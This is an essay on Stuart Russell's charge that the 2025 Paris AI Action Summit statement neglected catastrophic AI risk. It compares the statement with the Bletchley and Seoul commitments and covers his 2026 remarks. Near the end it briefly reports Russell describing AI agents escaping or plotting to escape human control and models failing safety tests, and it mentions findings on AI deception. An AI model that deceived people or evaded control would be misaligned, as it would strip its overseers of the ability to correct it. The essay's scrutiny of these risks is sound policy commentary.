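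In a statement quoted in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI*, Russell said that highly capable AI was "likely to be the biggest event in human history" and that the world must make sure it was not the last. He added that the conference and "the cooperative spirit of the AI Summit series" gave him hope. That same week, Transformer, a publication about AI policy, obtained the draft statement that he condemned. He could consistently value the meetings and think the text was terrible.

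Emmanuel Macron of France and Narendra Modi of India co-chaired the summit on 10 and 11 February. Alistair Knott's *What happened at the Paris AI Summit* describes a meeting of political leaders, company heads and prominent researchers, including Russell, alongside a "rather cheesy media event" in an exhibition centre. The change of name from "Safety Summit" to "Action Summit" was deliberate. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* interprets "action" as AI adoption.

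Bengio's report received little attention at the Paris summit. It was discussed in a back room, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. Participants had to organise their own sessions on security threats and companies' safety frameworks in hotels around the city. At a workshop of government AI safety institutes, Knott heard speakers call the summit "a wasted opportunity" and complain that they should have heard more about the report. Most of these accounts come from people who wanted more discussion of safety, so their critical tone is unsurprising, but the accounts agree about what happened.

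### What the statement left out

Russell's "negligence" remark appears in *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, which Transformer published after the summit. Transformer quotes only five of his words and paraphrases him as objecting to the failure to address catastrophic risks.

Russell was reacting to a draft dated 30 January, but the governments hardly changed it. They filled in the number of participating countries, and the version reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) has a note limiting the statement to civil uses of AI, as at previous summits. The note excludes military AI, though The News quotes Russell as saying that one of his greatest fears is a weapon whose AI decides "who to attack, when to attack".

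The final text, which the Prime Minister of Canada published with the list of signatories, contains the word "risks" once, in a promise to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity". The signatories also promised to continue work on transparency and said several times that AI should be safe and trustworthy. They called the Bletchley and Seoul summits "essential" and noted the voluntary commitments launched there. They did not mention loss of control, biological weapons, cyberattacks or the International AI Safety Report.

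The contrast with those earlier summits is the best evidence for Russell's complaint. Transformer's *Leaked* compares the draft with what governments had agreed before. At Bletchley, countries including France declared that AI posed "significant risks", some from misuse and some from "unintended issues of control", and committed to building risk-based policies. At Seoul, governments agreed to identify thresholds at which an AI system's risks would be severe without adequate safeguards. They hoped to have proposals to consider before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contains no thresholds and no plan for developing them.

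This broke an intention more than a promise, because the Seoul text spoke of an "ambition". Many of the countries at Paris had also made no such commitment. In the Press Council of South Africa's *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, Reporters Without Borders counted 62 signatories, 32 more than at Bletchley, so at least half had not signed the Bletchley declaration. But France, the host, had signed it.

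"Negligence" is a stronger charge than omission. It usually means failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm, and the Bletchley signatories had plainly foreseen this one. Under a well-known test that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, a person who fails to take a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution would only make the harm less likely, P should be the reduction in probability.

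If work on thresholds would have cut the chance of a disaster killing ten million people by one in a million, it would have saved ten lives in expectation, which would easily justify some months of officials' time. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether the summit could have changed the probability at all. Adding a sentence about catastrophe to a non-binding statement would have taken very little effort and might have achieved very little. Thresholds had more potential, because with them governments would have known in advance when to act. Russell's charge is therefore more convincing about the abandoned work on thresholds than about the missing sentence.

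Whether the magnitude was "unprecedented" depends on how likely and how large the catastrophe is, and the experts who contributed to Bengio's report disagreed about that.

### Two refusals

Fifty-eight countries signed, including China, India and France, as did the European Union and the African Union Commission. The United States and the United Kingdom refused, for different reasons.

The British government's explanation sounded a little like Russell's. The government said that the declaration "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. But national security is a different concern from extinction, and soon afterwards the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Britain may also have wanted to stay close to Washington. Herbie Bradley, who used to work at the institute,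 had told Transformer before the summit that Britain should strongly consider not signing if the new US administration declined to sign.

JD Vance, the American vice-president, objected for the opposite reason. He told the summit that "the AI future will not be won by handwringing about safety" and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Transformer had also predicted that the draft's emphasis on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability would put off the Trump administration.

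These refusals weaken one possible defence of the statement, that it had to leave out catastrophic risk to get every country to sign. The country most likely to object did not sign anyway. A stronger text might have lost other signatures, but mentioning catastrophic risk probably would not by itself have lost China's, since China had signed the Bletchley declaration.

### The case for the summit

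Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for Macron, dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them. She had a point about loss of control, which existing systems could not yet cause, but she was wrong to say there was "no evidence", given the report's findings on deception and biological weapons.

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues more carefully in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025) that officials were embarrassed to endorse fears of extinction but afraid to dismiss them, so they adopted the vague term "AI safety". He regards those fears as a distraction from dangers that researchers can already study, such as AI that helps non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, spreads disinformation or carries out cyberattacks. Government AI safety institutes had been testing for such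 dangers, and in late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly assessed OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. MacCarthy worried that the institutes' name made people think they were full of staff worried about extinction.

This argument has some merit. It is much easier for an institute to test whether a model helps a novice plan an attack than whether a future model would escape control, and the institute needs political support to do either. But the argument does little to defend the Paris statement, whose signatories said nothing about weapons or cyberattacks. A biological attack would also be a catastrophe, so Russell's complaint, at least as Transformer paraphrased it, covers some of the risks that MacCarthy calls real.

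Russell's own conference also covered present harms, even though concern about extinction can crowd out other subjects. Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate in economics, spoke there about inequality and the power of large companies. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate, spoke about online lies, and Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research spoke about energy use.

The summit's defenders can also point out that it drew far more governments than Bletchley and Seoul, which had concentrated on safety, and that it covered more subjects. Governments in Paris discussed energy for the first time at these summits and welcomed an observatory, run with the International Energy Agency, to track AI's energy use. They also announced a network of observatories on jobs and a platform to support AI projects in the public interest, and promised to help developing countries build their own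 AI capacity. Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, a think tank, called the energy observatory an "important step forward" and the platform "promising", although he wanted stronger action on systemic risks.

But the commitments were thin even on present harms. Reporters Without Borders welcomed the pledge on information integrity but found no concrete measures to support it, and RUSI judged that discussion of current harms was also "notably muted".

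Russell's other well-known remark that week, made in the quarrel over growth, was "You cannot have innovation without safety," which MacCarthy quotes, citing the Financial Times. Taken literally, this is too strong, as one of Russell's own examples shows. In a January 2026 question-and-answer session summarised by Stellar Moments, he recalled that early household electricity often caused fires and electrocutions. Insurers responded by founding Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies electrical products, and he argued that electricity would have spread much less easily without it. Here the innovation came first, and the safety standards helped people adopt it.

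So the history supports a weaker claim, that safety rules can help an industry grow. That is still a reasonable answer to Vance, who treated safety mainly as a burden. But people could learn from house fires and fix the wiring, whereas Russell fears that losing control of AI would leave no chance to correct the mistake. His case for acting early depends more on that fear than on the benefits to industry.

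One part of the Paris statement served a purpose that Russell shares. The signatories reaffirmed their commitment to an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance, both under the United Nations. Governments in Paris therefore still supported shared scientific advice, even though they neglected the advice they already had. But the panel did not publish its preliminary report until July 2026, 17 months after the summit, which is a long wait if companies are already taking unacceptable risks, as Russell thinks they are.

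### What he repeated and what he changed

Russell also attended the next summit in the series, the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, where he gave AFP an interview on 17 February 2026. He said he had come because "it really helps if each of the governments understand this issue". As Fortune (2026) also reported, he accused governments of letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", which he called "a total dereliction of duty". He had made much the same charge in Paris the year before, though there he criticised governments for what they left out of a statement rather than for what they allowed companies to do.

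In an AFP interview carried by Courthouse News as *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, Russell said he believed that the head of every main AI company wanted to "disarm", but that none could do it alone because investors would fire them. This is a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off stopping together but each would lose out by stopping first. If he is right, appeals to the companies' consciences will not be enough, and governments have to bind all of them at once. Three days later in New Delhi, at Digital Watch's session *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), he added that countries must coordinate because the harms cross borders.

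Outsiders cannot check what chief executives told Russell privately, but he also cited public statements. He noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI had said AI could lead to human extinction. Russell told NDTV that Dario Amodei of Anthropic was the only chief executive to have said publicly that he wished he could stop. Another, whom Russell did not name, told him that the best case would be a "Chernobyl-scale disaster", because it would get governments to regulate.

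Some of his New Delhi remarks were about present harms. He said companies were creating "human imitators", whose natural use was to replace people, and that back-office jobs in India were especially exposed. He also saw a growing backlash among young people who felt handing over all their thinking to machines made them less human. These remarks brought him closer to the concerns the Paris organisers had wanted to put first.

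A week later, IASEAI held its second conference at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris. More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. Russell asked them to imagine, "just hypothetically", that the world was developing AGI and had set up tests, and that its systems then failed every test and behaved dangerously. The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* (2026) reports that he discussed AI agents escaping, or plotting to escape, human control, and that he thought such signals should prompt policymakers to act.

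In 2025 Russell argued mostly from what more capable systems might do. By 2026 he could point to experiments on existing systems. But "all those tests" exaggerates the results, since models that misbehaved usually made basic mistakes or got caught. The thresholds that governments discussed at Seoul could have settled whether such results should trigger action, so the lack of thresholds in the Paris statement looks worse in hindsight.

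Some of Russell's language has changed very little. At the first IASEAI conference, he said highly capable AI was "likely to be" the biggest event. When he backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025, he reused the line but said it "could be" the most significant. He still demands proof of safety before release, but in the January 2026 session he added that different harms justify different levels of tolerated risk. This makes the demand more practical than a single "cast-iron" standard for every kind of failure.

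He returned to the Chernobyl remark in a Guardian article in June 2026. According to the summary in AInauten's *Will it take a ‘Chernobyl-scale disaster’ for us to regulate AI?* (2026), he argued that Anthropic's most important recent news was about early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems find ways to make themselves more capable. He called for governments to license advanced models and set minimum standards before release. Waiting for a disaster to force such rules would work only if the disaster were small enough to recover from, as Chernobyl was.
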